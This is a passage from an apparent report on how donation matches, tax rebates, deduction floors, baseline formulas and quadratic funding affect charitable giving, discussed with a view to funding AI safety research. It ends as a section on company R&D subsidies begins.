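With equal limits, both subsidies came close to breaking even. The match still brought in 10 to 12 per cent more than the rebate, a much smaller difference than the earlier experiments suggested. Higgs and Uler conclude that replacing the American deduction with a match might do little for charities.

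### Misunderstanding

Participants may also fail to work out what a rebate does. Eckel and Grossman later gave 41 other students the same instructions and six sums to solve. Twenty-six got them all right, and Eckel and Grossman thought the others' mistakes would have narrowed the gap. But other evidence suggests confusion. Higgs and Uler note that similar gaps occur in experiments on consumer goods and investments, which don't involve generosity. They also cite a 2006 experiment by Douglas Davis, who asked people to choose the total the charity would receive and found no gap.

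Sasaki, Ishihara and Kato (2026), in *Rebate versus Matching, Again*, addressed both objections in one experiment. They asked 2,400 Japanese adults how much of 1,000 yen (about $7.50) to give to a nature conservation charity, and carried out the decisions of a randomly chosen tenth. One group of 480 had no subsidy. A second group automatically received a 1:1 match, and a third a 50 per cent rebate. The last two groups were offered the match and the rebate respectively, and could choose whether to use it.

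Each participant answered the donation question twice, once with a limit of 1,000 yen and once with a limit of 500. Sasaki and colleagues compared gifts of up to 500 yen under the match with gifts of up to 1,000 yen under the rebate, so that the charity could get at most 1,000 yen in both cases. They also gave participants an eight-question quiz on how the schemes work.

In the groups with an assigned subsidy, the match's lead over tax relief was 271 yen per person with unequal limits but 59 yen with equal ones. It fell further, to 26 yen, which is not statistically significant, among the roughly half of participants who got at least six quiz questions right. Among the rest it was 101 yen.

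Higgs and Uler object to equalising the limits by capping the match as well, because this might distort behaviour under both subsidies. But most of the gap disappeared both in their experiment, which loosened the limit on rebates, and in Sasaki and colleagues' experiment, which tightened the limit on matches.

### When donors have to opt in

Donors have to claim tax relief, and many matches also require them to find an eligible appeal. In the groups where the subsidy was optional, the match again brought the charity more than the rebate did. The difference was 98 yen among people who understood the schemes.

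Of these people, 65 per cent took the match and 64 per cent took the rebate, but the two subsidies attracted different kinds of people. As a result, the match added 211 yen per person offered it, nearly as much as the 236 yen it added when everyone had it. The rebate added only 113 yen, down from 210.

Sasaki and colleagues worked this out in two steps.

1. An offer can only change the giving of people who accept it. Dividing the match's 211 yen by the 65 per cent who accepted gives 323 yen per taker. The same sum for the rebate gives 177 yen.
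2. Assigning the subsidy to everyone also reaches those who would have declined. Dividing the extra giving from assignment by the share who declined gives 73 yen per decliner for the match and 267 yen for the rebate.

The match therefore attracted the people whose giving it raised most, while the rebate, if anything, attracted those whose giving it raised least. For each extra 100 yen that people had said in an earlier survey they would give, they were about two percentage points more likely to take the match, but not noticeably more likely to take the rebate. Those who took the rebate ended up keeping a good deal more for themselves, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that many of them mainly wanted the refund.

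A refund on a gift the donor would have made anyway is a pure windfall, so when such donors choose to claim refunds, tax relief is more wasteful than it appears in a trial that assigns subsidies. In the Japanese figures, the match added 0.76 yen per yen of subsidy when it was assigned and 0.84 when it was optional. The rebate added 0.71 when assigned and about 0.63 when optional, assuming that those who chose it would otherwise have given as much as everyone else.

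The evidence on rebates is weaker than that on matches. The difference between people who chose the rebate and the average participant could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The pattern also reversed among people who understood the schemes poorly. In that group, the match led the rebate by 101 yen when the schemes were assigned and trailed it by 3 yen when they were optional. Averaged across both halves of the sample, the match led by roughly 60 yen when assigned and 50 yen when optional, so choice hardly mattered overall. The result for people who understood the schemes is probably the better guide to a tax credit for large gifts, because those donors usually know what they are claiming.

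Outside the experiment, donors have to do more than click to opt in. Sasaki and colleagues cite a mail appeal in which 73 per cent of donors accepted a match but only 38 per cent accepted a rebate. If the donors who skip the paperwork would have given the same amount anyway, the treasury avoids paying them a windfall. If the rebate would have led them to give more, the charity loses that extra money.

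### The average of 26 papers

The July 2026 revision of *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025) pools 137 experimental estimates from 26 papers and puts the average elasticity at −2.44 for matches and −0.73 for rebates.

The estimates for matches are well beyond −1 and those for rebates fall short of it, but −1 is the break-even value for only part of the data. Where a paper reports no elasticity, Clochard and colleagues divide the percentage change in giving by the percentage change in price. A 50 per cent subsidy breaks even when it doubles what the charity receives, which is a 100 per cent rise in giving for a 50 per cent cut in price, so the break-even value on this scale is −2. For a price cut of a third, it is −1.5.

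The −2 threshold does not apply to the whole average either, because the average mixes two scales. Where a paper reports its own elasticity, Clochard and colleagues keep it, and some of these figures, such as Eckel and Grossman's −1.07, come from a formula in which −1 is break-even. For a 50 per cent subsidy, the right threshold for the average is therefore somewhere between −1 and −2. When Clochard and colleagues calculated as many elasticities as possible by the percentage method, the overall average barely changed. The table shows what the averages would mean on each scale.

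| | Added per subsidy dollar if −1 is break-even | Added per subsidy dollar if −2 is break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Match, −2.44 | $1.63 | $1.10 |
| Rebate, −0.73 | $0.79 | $0.53 |

Rebates fail on both scales, while matches pass on both, though only narrowly on the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for matches, −3.2 to −1.7, includes −2.

The estimates also show some publication bias. Less precise estimates tend to show stronger responses, as one would expect if researchers and journals leave weak results unpublished. Correcting for this cuts the overall average from −1.75 to −1.12. Clochard and colleagues give no separate corrected figures for matches and rebates. If the match average shrank in the same proportion, it would be about −1.6, which breaks even on one scale but not on the other.

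The averages are also less certain than they look. Nearly all the variation between estimates reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, and a new study could plausibly find an overall elasticity anywhere between −4.3 and 0.8. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, Clochard and colleagues used a different selection of 151 estimates and got averages of −1.98 and −0.87.

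Charities receive more under a match than under a rebate of equal value, though the size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The gap is smaller in field experiments than in the laboratory, but it doesn't disappear. People in field experiments are less attentive to the offer, and many are past donors who may realise that the two subsidies are worth much the same. Large donors to AI safety research probably resemble these people more than they resemble laboratory students with $10. The donor's own payment, before any match or refund, responds about equally to both subsidies, so most of the extra money charities receive under a match is the matching money itself.

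### Can warm glow explain the gap?

Donors who write the same cheque with or without a match may not be making a mistake. Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2021), in *Impure Impact Giving*, propose that donors value both the money they hand over, which gives them a warm glow, and the total the charity receives, which is their impact. A rebate lowers the price of both, but a match lowers only the price of impact, because each dollar handed over still costs the donor a dollar.

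In the simple version of the model that Sasaki and colleagues use, write *e* for the rebate elasticity and *γ* for the weight on warm glow, from zero to one. The match elasticity is then

−*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*e*,

which is a weighted average of −1 and the rebate elasticity. If donors care only about what they hand over, *γ* is one, and they write the same cheque with or without a match. If they care only about impact, *γ* is zero and the two subsidies work equally well. Averages from earlier studies put *e* at about −0.46 and *γ* at about 0.51, which makes the match elasticity −0.74.

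On this theory, the match elasticity is a weighted average of the rebate elasticity and −1, so it always lies between them. A match therefore does better than a rebate when the rebate elasticity is weaker than −1, and worse when it is stronger. Turning a rebate into a match can bring a subsidy closer to break-even, which is at −1, but can't move it from one side to the other. The theory also can't explain the pooled averages of −2.44 for matches and −0.73 for rebates, which lie on opposite sides of −1. Either the mixture of scales has inflated the match figure, or something besides warm glow affected giving in those experiments.

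Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm tested their theory in a high-stakes setting outside the laboratory by estimating donors' elasticities for both a match and a real tax rebate. The estimates contradicted older models of giving but fitted the new one. They also argue that a match elasticity alone doesn't measure donors' price sensitivity, because it also reflects warm glow.

The equal elasticities that lead Higgs and Uler to doubt the theory seem to be weak evidence against it. The theory generally predicts unequal elasticities, but with their rebate elasticity of −0.85, the formula puts the match elasticity between −0.85 and −1, and they measured −0.90. The extra 10 to 12 per cent that matches brought in is harder to explain, because it was about as large for a small subsidy as for a big one, and the theory predicts that it should grow with the subsidy. Higgs and Uler suggest that donors feel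 no glow for money they get back, and that a match simply makes people a little more generous. Sasaki and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.17, with a margin of error that includes zero, so warm glow may account for little of the gap among people who understand the offer.

### What happens when real taxes change?

Experimental rebates are small and arrive within the hour, whereas real tax relief can involve thousands of dollars, a form and a wait of many months. To measure how donors respond to tax relief, economists use tax records and look for changes that alter the price of giving for some people more than for others. *More Giving or More Givers?* (Almunia, Guceri and colleagues, 2020) uses every British self-assessment return from 2005 to 2013 and a large reform in 2010. Such records let economists separate existing donors giving more from new people starting to give.

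Hung, Lu and Hung (2026), in *Are Donors Sensitive to the Price of Giving?*, call the evidence so far inconsistent. Higgs and Uler describe an elasticity of around −1 as the widely accepted figure from tax data, but note that estimates are sensitive to the data and the method. At that elasticity, donations would rise by roughly as much as the tax relief costs the government. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How Tax Policy Affects Charitable Giving* pools 52 studies from 1975 to 2023 and finds a larger effect, with donations rising by $1.30 for each extra dollar of tax benefit. Philanthropy Roundtable is an association of donors, who gain from tax relief, so its estimate warrants some caution.

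These figures are mostly larger in magnitude than the −0.73 from experiments with rebates. Unequal limits on giving explain some of the difference, since a donor with a salary rarely reaches the limit. Time may explain more. Eckel and Grossman cite work by Charles Clotfelter on American tax returns from around 1970, in which only about half of the long-run response to a tax change appeared within two years. Tax data can also overstate the response, because donors who expect their tax rate to fall can bring next year's gift forward. Giving in the first year then looks like a strong response, even though the charity gets nothing extra over the two years.

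Repealing tax relief altogether is rarer, and Cagé, Guillot and Huang (2026), in *Should Charitable and Political Donations Benefit from Similar Tax Treatments?*, asked people to imagine it. Their survey, published by the World Inequality Lab, covered 12,600 French adults in April 2022. France gives donors a tax credit worth 66 per cent of the gift. Half the respondents answered questions about giving to charities and half about giving to political parties. Within each half, different groups considered the existing credit, an immediate refund of 66 per cent, a match of two euros for each euro given, or no subsidy.

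Under the existing credit, 42 per cent would consider giving to charity in the next year, and those people planned to give about €285. Abolishing the credit cut planned charitable giving by about a third. Cagé and colleagues put the elasticity at −0.18. This figure also depends on the scale, because abolition nearly triples the price of giving a euro, from 34 cents to a euro. On the scale where −1 is break-even, the same drop gives an elasticity of about −0.4. If every donor claimed the credit, it would add about 50 cents of giving for each euro it cost the state. The true figure is somewhat higher, because donors who owe no income tax cost the state nothing.

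Planned political giving did not fall without the credit, so the whole credit for those gifts is a windfall. Fewer than 6 per cent of respondents planned to give to a party. People with strong convictions may give regardless of price, and some donors to AI safety could do the same, though nobody has tested this.

The match reduced the share of people willing to give to charity by 5 to 6 percentage points, but those still willing planned to give more. Because charities would receive three euros for each euro a donor gave, they would still get more than twice as much as under the credit, if people did what they said. The cost to the state would also rise steeply. The immediate refund made no significant difference, so the long wait for the tax credit does not seem to discourage giving.

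The drop in willing donors fits poorly with the idea that people find matches more attractive than tax relief. The drop was concentrated among centre-right voters, who tend to have high incomes. Cagé and colleagues think some of them donate to lower their tax bill and lose interest when the subsidy goes to the charity instead.

### Who gets the deduction?

Experiments offer everyone the same rebate, but a tax deduction is worth more to people with higher tax rates. In most countries tax rates rise with income, so the deduction subsidises the richest donors at the highest rate.

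Under the rules for 2023, the American standard deduction left many people without tax relief for their gifts, and it could also treat similar donors differently. Taxpayers could deduct either their actual expenses, such as mortgage interest and gifts, or a flat standard amount. Suppose the standard amount was $14,000 and a donor had $10,000 of deductible expenses besides gifts. The donor's first $4,000 of gifts would save no tax. A neighbour with the same income who supported the same laboratory, but whose bigger mortgage brought those expenses to $14,000, would get relief from the first dollar given.

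A tax credit at a single rate doesn't give richer donors a higher rate of relief, but it can still exclude people who owe no income tax. The French credit, worth 66 per cent of a gift to anyone who owes enough tax, does so because the state doesn't pay out the unused part. A match would reach these people, and Cagé and colleagues expect it to turn some young and poor non-donors into donors. They also find that, among people who already give, the oldest and richest would increase their gifts most, so a large share of the public money would still go to causes the rich prefer.

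Giving the rich the highest rate of subsidy would make some sense if they responded most to the price of giving, because less of their subsidy would then be windfall. Eckel and Grossman report that Clotfelter and Steuerle found that they did in American tax data from 1975, with an elasticity of about −0.4 in the lowest income group and −0.7 in the next. An earlier study by Feldstein and Clotfelter found the opposite.

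Differences in tax relief between donors also matter to foundations, because a match comes on top of whatever relief the donor already has. Suppose an engineer and a graduate student each give $500 to a safety charity, and a foundation matches both gifts, so the charity receives $1,000 for each. The engineer pays the top tax rate and deducts the gift, which brings its cost down to $315. The student takes the standard deduction and pays the full $500. The engineer therefore pays 31.5 cents for each dollar the charity receives, and the student pays 50 cents.

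## Which formula pays least for gifts that would have been made anyway?

A plain match or tax deduction subsidizes every dollar of a gift, including the first, which the donor was most likely to give anyway. A funder can limit the subsidy to part of each gift or to certain donors, but most such limits also remove the incentive for some donors who would have responded to it.

Suppose a safety laboratory has three potential donors. Without a match, A gives $1,000 a year, B gives $500 and C gives nothing. With a 1:1 match on every gift, A still gives $1,000, B gives $800 and C gives $300. The match costs $2,100, and the donors give $600 more than they would without it. The other $1,500 of the match, on A's $1,000 and B's first $500, is windfall. The laboratory still gets $4,200 instead of $1,500, or $1.29 more for each dollar of match.

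Now suppose the funder matches only increases over last year's gift, and everybody responds as before. A earns no match, while B and C earn $300 each. The funder pays $600 and donors give the same $600 of new money, so the laboratory gets an extra $2 for each dollar of match. But the laboratory receives $1,500 less than under the full match, so the saving is worthwhile only if the funder has another good use for the money.

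In theory, donors should respond at least as strongly as they would to the full match. Both formulas match B's next dollar above $500 with another dollar. But under the full match, the laboratory has already received an extra $500, so a donor who cares about the total may feel less need to add to it. In practice, some donors will find the rule confusing, and A may resent getting no match despite years of loyalty.

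### Baselines and the ratchet

Last year's gift is an easy baseline to find because the charity has it on file. But giving more this year raises next year's baseline, a problem known as the ratchet. B gives $800 in the first year and earns a $300 match. In the second year B's baseline is $800, so the same gift would earn nothing and B goes back to $500. That lowers the baseline to $500 for the third year and the cycle repeats, so B gives the extra $300 every other year.

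A donor who plans ahead may hardly respond at all. Suppose B's salary is rising and B means to give a little more every year. An extra dollar this year earns a dollar of match now, but it raises next year's baseline by a dollar and so loses a dollar of match then. B has only brought the match forward by a year, which at 5 per cent interest is worth just under 5 cents. (Incremental tax credits for companies' research have had the same trouble.)

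A, who never responded to the match, can exploit the baseline by delaying a gift. If A gives nothing this year and $2,000 next year, next year's baseline is zero and the match pays $2,000. All $2,000 is windfall, and it equals what the full match would have paid on A's gifts over the two years.

Setting the baseline at the average of the last three years helps only a little. An extra dollar today raises the baseline by 33 cents in each of the next three years, so the donor still loses the whole dollar of match, but more gradually. At 5 per cent interest, that delay gives the donor an incentive of about 9 cents.

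A better remedy is to set the baseline at what each donor gave before anyone had heard of the match, and keep it there for several years. B can then earn $300 every year by continuing to give $800. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated. If B gets a pay rise and would have given $700 by the fourth year anyway, $200 of that year's match is windfall. If A loses a job and would now give only $400, A would have to add $600 before earning any match, which removes the incentive.

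A baseline also has to include gifts to other safety charities. If the laboratory counts only gifts to itself, donor A can move the usual $1,000 there from another safety charity and earn a $1,000 match as a new donor. A tax authority can check all of a donor's declared gifts, but a foundation usually can't. Any funder offering a match has to decide which gifts count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety charities, does this for its matching pledges.

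### Caps, minimum gifts, campaign thresholds and new donors

The table shows how other common rules would apply to the three donors, assuming that anyone whose extra giving would not be matched gives what they would have given without a match.

| What the funder matches 1:1 | Cost of match | New donor money | Windfall | Who loses the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gifts | $2,100 | $600 | $1,500 | Nobody |
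| Increases over last year | $600 | $600 | $0 | Nobody at first, then B and C through the ratchet |
| The first $500 from each donor | $1,300 | $300 | $1,000 | B |
| Gifts of at least $600 | $1,800 | $300 | $1,500 | C |
| All gifts, if donors give $2,000 in total | $2,100 | $600 | $1,500 | Everybody, if the target looks out of reach |
| Gifts from new donors | $300 | $300 | $0 | B |

Capping the match for each donor limits what the funder can lose on A, but the funder still matches the dollars most likely to be given anyway. B would have given $500 without help, and the match stops at $500, so B gets a $500 windfall and no reason to give more. The obvious way to cheat is to split a gift. If A and A's spouse each give $500, the cap doesn't reduce their match.

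Most funders cap the whole pool instead. With a pool of $1,000, the result depends on who gives first. If A does, the entire pool matches a gift that A would have made anyway, and nothing remains for B and C. If B and C give first, half of the pool matches new giving. Fundraisers who ring their most loyal donors first may therefore be choosing the worst order. If everyone expects the pool to run out, a donor's extra dollar uses up match money that would have gone to somebody else's gift, so the price of giving is a dollar again.

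A minimum gift does not reduce A's windfall, and it excludes C. Small donors can get round it by pooling their money in one person's name or by combining two years of gifts into one. Epperson and Reif's (2019) review of the experiments, *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, describes a trial at an opera house that matched only gifts of €50 or more. It raised about as much as a match on all gifts, mainly because most donors gave at least €50 anyway.

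A campaign threshold makes the match depend on the total that donors give. With a target of $2,000, C's $300 decides whether the laboratory gets a $2,100 match, because the donors reach only $1,800 without it. C therefore has a strong incentive to give, if C knows this. With a target of $1,500, the laboratory would succeed even if no donor responded to the match, and with a target of $2,500, B and C might as well ignore it. When the target is met, A and B's windfall is as large as under a plain match. If the target is $2,000, a laboratory stuck at $1,900 also has an incentive to ask a friendly board member for $100, which would release a $2,000 match.

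Some evidence suggests that people are more likely to give when they feel their gift could decide whether the match is paid. Epperson and Reif report an experiment by Gee and Schreck in which a charity's former students were put into groups of ten, and the charity received an extra $50 if enough members of a group gave. Without a match, 1.6 per cent of people gave. Requiring three donors raised that share by about two percentage points. Requiring only one or two had no clear effect, though the experiment could not reliably distinguish between the effects of the different thresholds.

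A match for new donors looks as efficient as the baseline, but it misses B, who would have given $300 more. A can also qualify as new by giving through a spouse or, if "new" means no gift last year, by skipping a year. Every charity gains some donors each year without a match, and the match on their gifts is windfall. Other new donors may have switched from a rival charity, although Epperson and Reif cite data from a website for school projects where matched projects did not seem to take gifts from unmatched ones.

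### Do higher match rates bring in more?

In August 2005 an American civil liberties charity wrote to 50,083 previous donors. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, randomly assigned a third of them to an ordinary letter and the rest to a letter offering a match of 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1. Donors offered a match gave an average of 97 cents per letter, 19 per cent more than the control group's 81 cents. They gave no more at the higher rates than at 1:1.

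| | No match | 1:1 | 2:1 | 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who gave | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Donors gave, per letter | $0.81 | $0.94 | $1.03 | $0.94 |
| Match due, per letter | none | $0.94 | $2.05 | $2.81 |
| New donor money per dollar of match | – | 13 cents | 10 cents | 4 cents |

Judging by the averages, 87 per cent of the match was windfall at both 1:1 and 3:1, and 79 per cent at 2:1. Going from 1:1 to 3:1 therefore tripled the windfall without bringing in more money from donors. The exact figures in the bottom row are uncertain because so few people replied.

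Karlan and List also varied the cap on the matching pool. Some letters stated a cap of $25,000, others $50,000 or $100,000, and some stated none. Giving showed no clear pattern across these groups. Epperson and Reif caution that a cap may matter more for a large charity with enough donors to use up the matching money.

Knowing in advance which donors will respond would help, but the evidence conflicts. Karlan and List found the match more effective among people who had given small amounts before, and slightly more effective among those who hadn't yet given that year. A later experiment by the same two economists and Eldar Shafir found instead that the match worked better on people who had already given that year. Politics mattered more in the 2005 letters. The match raised giving by 55 per cent in states that had voted for George W. Bush and had almost no effect elsewhere, perhaps because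 supporters of a liberal charity in conservative states felt a greater need for allies.

### Announcing the gift instead of matching with it

The ordinary letter in the 2005 experiment did not mention a large donor, so the 19 per cent rise includes any effect of learning that somebody else had offered a large sum. *Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2010) separated the effect of that news from the effect of the match. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera asked its customers to support a project for disadvantaged children, sending each of four letters to about 3,750 people. One was a plain appeal. Another said that a donor had already committed €60,000, and the other two said that the same donor would use up to €60,000 to match gifts, at either 50 cents or a euro for each euro given.

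| Letter | Share who gave | Average gift | Donors gave, per 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain appeal | 3.7% | €74 | €279 |
| €60,000 lead gift announced | 3.5% | €132 | €462 |
| 50 per cent match | 4.2% | €101 | €421 |
| 1:1 match | 4.2% | €92 | €385 |

Announcing the lead gift nearly doubled the average donation. Offering the same money as a match made giving cheaper for donors but drew smaller gifts than the announcement did. Huck and Rasul conclude that a charity free to use a large gift as it likes should just announce it. If the large donor will give only through a match, the charity should accept, because it will still receive far more than it would from a plain appeal.

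If a foundation that would have funded the laboratory anyway calls its grant a match, it may reduce what other donors give, and it misleads them about what their gifts achieve. Simply announcing the grant is more honest and, on these figures, raises more money. The usual explanation is that other donors take a large gift as a sign that the project is good. This should matter somewhat in AI safety research, where few donors can judge a technical proposal for themselves.

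The evidence from other trials is less clear. *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity* (2008), by Rondeau and List, likewise found in a field experiment that announcing a large gift increased donations and that matching did not. *Matching Donations Without Crowding Out?* (2017), by Adena and Huck, found a mixed result at the Frankfurt opera, which sent about 6,100 letters announcing a €30,000 lead gift and about as many offering a 1:1 match. The share of people giving was 2.1 per cent with the match and 1.5 per cent with the lead gift, but among those who gave, the typical gift was about a fifth smaller with the match after adjusting for differences between the groups.

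That fall doesn't necessarily mean that anybody gave less, because a match that attracts people who give €20 lowers the average gift even if everyone else gives the same as before. But Adena and Huck think larger donors did reduce their gifts, as the theory predicts for people who care about what the charity receives. Donors gave €2.30 per letter under the match and €1.84 with the lead gift, but two exceptionally large donations account for much of the difference. If each had been €1,000, the largest amount anyone gave in the other groups, the match figure would have been €1.97.

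Adena and Huck also tested a match that went to a different children's project at the same opera. People then had less reason to cut their own gifts, because the match no longer funded the project they were giving to. The fall in the typical gift was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but total giving per letter was not clearly different from giving under the ordinary match.

In *How Can We Improve Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving?*, Adena counts five field experiments that compare a 1:1 match with a lead gift. The price elasticity was below one in three of them, so the match reduced what donors themselves gave, and above one in the other two. One of those two was in Kyrgyzstan. According to *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, on Steffen Huck's website, it covered 185,000 people, and matching raised total giving by 37 per cent because poorer donors are much more sensitive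 to price. Well-paid engineers who give to AI safety are probably more like the opera-goers than the donors in Kyrgyzstan.

### What happens after the match ends?

If a match persuades donors to bring next year's gift forward, the funder has paid only to have it made earlier. Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, followed students at the University of Zurich, who decide each semester whether to give 7 francs to one hardship fund and 5 francs to another. For one semester, the university told 600 randomly chosen students that an anonymous donor would add 3 or 6 francs if they gave to both.

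From the semester before the match to the semester with it, the share of students giving to both funds rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matched group and fell by 2.7 points among the other students. In the semester after the match, the matched group was 4.1 points behind the other students. Some students who had moved from one fund to two then stopped giving instead of returning to one. Over the whole period, the match had no clear effect on the share giving to both funds and slightly increased the share giving to neither.

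Bringing gifts forward doesn't explain all of this. Students who had always given the full 12 francs could not have given more during the match, yet afterwards they averaged 10.6 francs, against 11.1 for similar students who had never seen the offer. Meier suspects that a temporary incentive weakens people's own motivation. But the evidence is fairly weak. The matched group had given slightly less before the experiment, the 4.1-point gap is only marginally significant, and the effect faded within a year.

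Other studies that Epperson and Reif review found no lasting harm. Passengers of a German coach company who were offered a 1:1 match on carbon offsets continued to offset more after the offer ended, though those offered a 3:1 match did not. The safest course for a funder is to count gifts for at least a year after the match before deciding how much it added.

### Thresholds set for each donor

A single minimum gift is too low for A and too high for C. Adena and Huck, in *Personalized fundraising*, tested a formula that pays a fixed bonus when a donor passes a personal threshold based on their previous gift. The best threshold was about 75 per cent above that gift.

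B, who gave $500 last year, would have to give $875 to earn the bonus. If the bonus is $300 and B gives the $875, the funder pays $300 for $375 of new donor money. If B decides that $875 is too much, the funder pays nothing. A would have to give $1,750 and would probably keep giving $1,000, so A's windfall disappears. The main losers are people like B who would have given $800 under an ordinary match but see no point in trying for $875.

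C has no previous gift, but Adena reports that the method also worked for new donors when the opera predicted their gifts from a few personal characteristics. But when the threshold is the same for everyone, large donors tend to reduce their gifts to that amount, while small donors either give more to reach it or give up.

Personal thresholds bring back the ratchet if the charity repeats them. B's $875 gift this year would set next year's threshold at about $1,530, and a donor who understood the formula would do better to give little one year and a lot the next. The charity would be safer using personal thresholds for a single appeal, or basing them on characteristics that donors can't easily change.

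### The American floor on deductions

Since the start of 2026, American tax law has used a floor for much the same purpose as a baseline. People who itemise can deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 0.5 per cent of their adjusted gross income, which is roughly income before the main deductions.

Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, give the example of a donor with an income of $500,000 who gives $20,000 in cash. The donor cannot deduct the first $2,500, which leaves a deduction of $17,500. If the donor's top tax rate is 35 per cent, the deduction now saves $6,125 in tax, down from $7,000 under the old rules. The treasury keeps the $875 difference, but the donor's next dollar of giving still costs 65 cents, so the incentive to give more is unchanged.

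The floor removes only a small part of the windfall. If the household would have given $18,000 without any tax relief, the floor cuts the windfall from $6,300 to $5,425. Eliminating the windfall would require a floor of 3.6 per cent of income. A neighbour with the same income who gives $2,000 loses all $700 of relief, because gifts up to $2,500 no longer qualify.

The floor depends on income, not on past gifts, so a larger gift this year does not raise next year's floor. Donors can still reduce its effect by bunching several years' gifts into one. A household that gives $20,000 in each of two years loses $2,500 of deductions twice, but if it gives $40,000 in one year and nothing in the other, it loses $2,500 only once and saves $875 in tax. Donors usually lose the disallowed amount permanently, as Taylor explains in *Ask the Editor, March 20*, a Kiplinger tax column. The exception is for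 donors whose gifts exceed the annual limit on deductions and who therefore carry some forward to later years.

At the same time, the tax saving for donors in the top bracket was limited to at most 35 cents per dollar deducted, so giving a dollar now costs them 65 cents, up from 63. Companies also became subject to a floor of 1 per cent of taxable income, which is higher than the floor for individuals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New limitations on charitable deductions take effect in 2026* (2025). A company with taxable income of $500 million therefore gets no deduction for its first $5 million of gifts.

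People who don't itemise got the opposite formula, a cap, which subsidises only the first dollars they give. They can now deduct cash gifts of up to $1,000, or $2,000 for a couple filing jointly, as the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions* sets out. A single person who pays tax at 22 per cent and already gives $1,500 every year gets a $220 windfall and no tax incentive to give more. The deduction does create an incentive for someone who would otherwise give $300.

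### Rewarding gifts above the average

A funder can also set the baseline by looking at what other people give. In 1996 the economist Josef Falkinger proposed a formula that pays each member of a group a fraction *b* of the amount by which their gift exceeds the average gift of the others, and charges those who fall short at the same rate:

reward = *b* × (own gift − average gift of the others).

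If *b* is 50 per cent, giving another dollar costs any donor 50 cents, as it would with a 1:1 match. Suppose A, B and C again give $1,000, $800 and $300.

| Donor | Gift | Average of the other two | Reward or charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $550 | +$225 |
| B | $800 | $650 | +$75 |
| C | $300 | $900 | −$300 |

The rewards and charges always add up to zero, so the formula needs no outside money. A still receives $225 for a gift that A would have made anyway, but the money comes from C. C would do even worse by giving nothing, since the charge would then be $450.

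In theory, the right choice of *b* produces the efficient amount of research, where the donors' benefits from another dollar of research add up to a dollar. Each of *n* donors gives until their own benefit from another dollar of research equals its price to them, 1 − *b*. The benefits then add up to *n*(1 − *b*), which equals one when *b* = 1 − 1/*n*. For three donors, *b* should be two thirds. Falkinger later tested the formula in the laboratory with Ernst Fehr and others, and contributions moved quickly towards the efficient level.

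A government could make C pay through the tax system, but a charity can't bill somebody who declines to give. If the charity pays the rewards and drops the charges, the scheme costs $300, and C has no incentive until C's gift passes $900. Comparing people with others on similar incomes would be fairer to C, but the charge would still be compulsory.

Collusion weakens the incentive to give too. If A alone gives $100 less, A's reward falls by $50. If A and B agree to give $100 less each, each one's reward falls by only $25, because each has also lowered the average the other has to beat. If all three cut by the same amount, their rewards don't change. The group can't take money from a funder this way, because the scheme has no outside money, but the laboratory gets less.

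A voluntary version could use prizes without charges. Epperson and Reif describe a laboratory experiment by Charness and Holder that matched a gift only if it was at least as large as the median. This did no better than an ordinary 1:1 match. When participants formed teams of three and earned the match only if their team gave at least as much as the median team, they gave significantly more than under any other formula.

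### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a formula in 2018 that favours projects with many supporters. Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

total = (√*g*₁ + √*g*₂ + … + √*g*ₙ)².

The funder pays the difference between this total and what the donors gave. With a single donor the difference is zero, because squaring a square root returns the original gift. If A gives $1,000 and B gives $500, the total is (31.6 + 22.4)², or about $2,914, so the subsidy is about $1,414. If A still gives $1,000 but B gives $800 and a third donor, C, gives $300, the total rises to about $5,964 and the subsidy to about $3,864.

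In the first case, A and B give only what they would have given anyway, so the $1,414 the formula pays is all windfall, nearly as much as the $1,500 windfall from a plain match. The windfall is far larger when many donors would have given anyway. If 100 people each give $10 every year regardless, the laboratory receives $100,000 in total, and the entire $99,000 subsidy is windfall.

The case for the formula is that it makes the project's size reflect everyone's benefit. Another dollar from a donor who has given *g* raises the total by the sum of the square roots of all the donations, divided by √*g*. A donor who considers only their own benefit therefore gives until their benefit from another dollar of research equals √*g* divided by that sum. Across all donors, these fractions add up to one, which is the condition for the ideal amount of research. The smallest donors get the strongest incentive.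 For example, when A has given $1,000 and B $800, C's first dollar raises the laboratory's total by about $121.

No funder can promise that to an unlimited number of people. Gitcoin, which supports open-source software, and other platforms that use the formula therefore set a fixed pool and scale the payments down to fit. If the subsidies under the formula total $5,000 across all projects and the pool holds $1,000, each project gets a fifth of its subsidy, and the laboratory's $3,864 becomes about $773. The ideal result no longer holds, because much of the subsidy that a new gift brings to one project comes out of the others' shares. If the laboratory is the only project and the pool is sure to run out, a new gift brings it no extra subsidy.

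Splitting a gift among several names only evades a cap under an ordinary match, but under this formula it greatly increases the subsidy. If A gives $1,000 in one name and nobody else gives, the subsidy is zero. If A gives $100 under each of ten names, the total is $10,000 and the subsidy is $9,000. Identity checks can stop A from inventing donors, but not from handing $100 each to nine real friends who donate it in their own names. Buterin later suggested reducing the subsidy for pairs of people who often support the same projects. In a small field such as AI safety, that would also penalise honest donors who know one another and agree about which laboratories are good.

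## What have tax credits and grants for company research added?

Much AI safety research takes place inside AI companies, and companies respond to subsidies differently from donors. A company funds research for profit rather than the warm glow of giving, so it weighs the cost after the subsidy against the likely return. It also runs many projects at once, and a grant for one can free cash for the others or pull researchers away from them. Most of the evidence on how companies respond comes from manufacturing, where governments have subsidised research and development (R&D) for decades.

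### Paying for all research or only for increases

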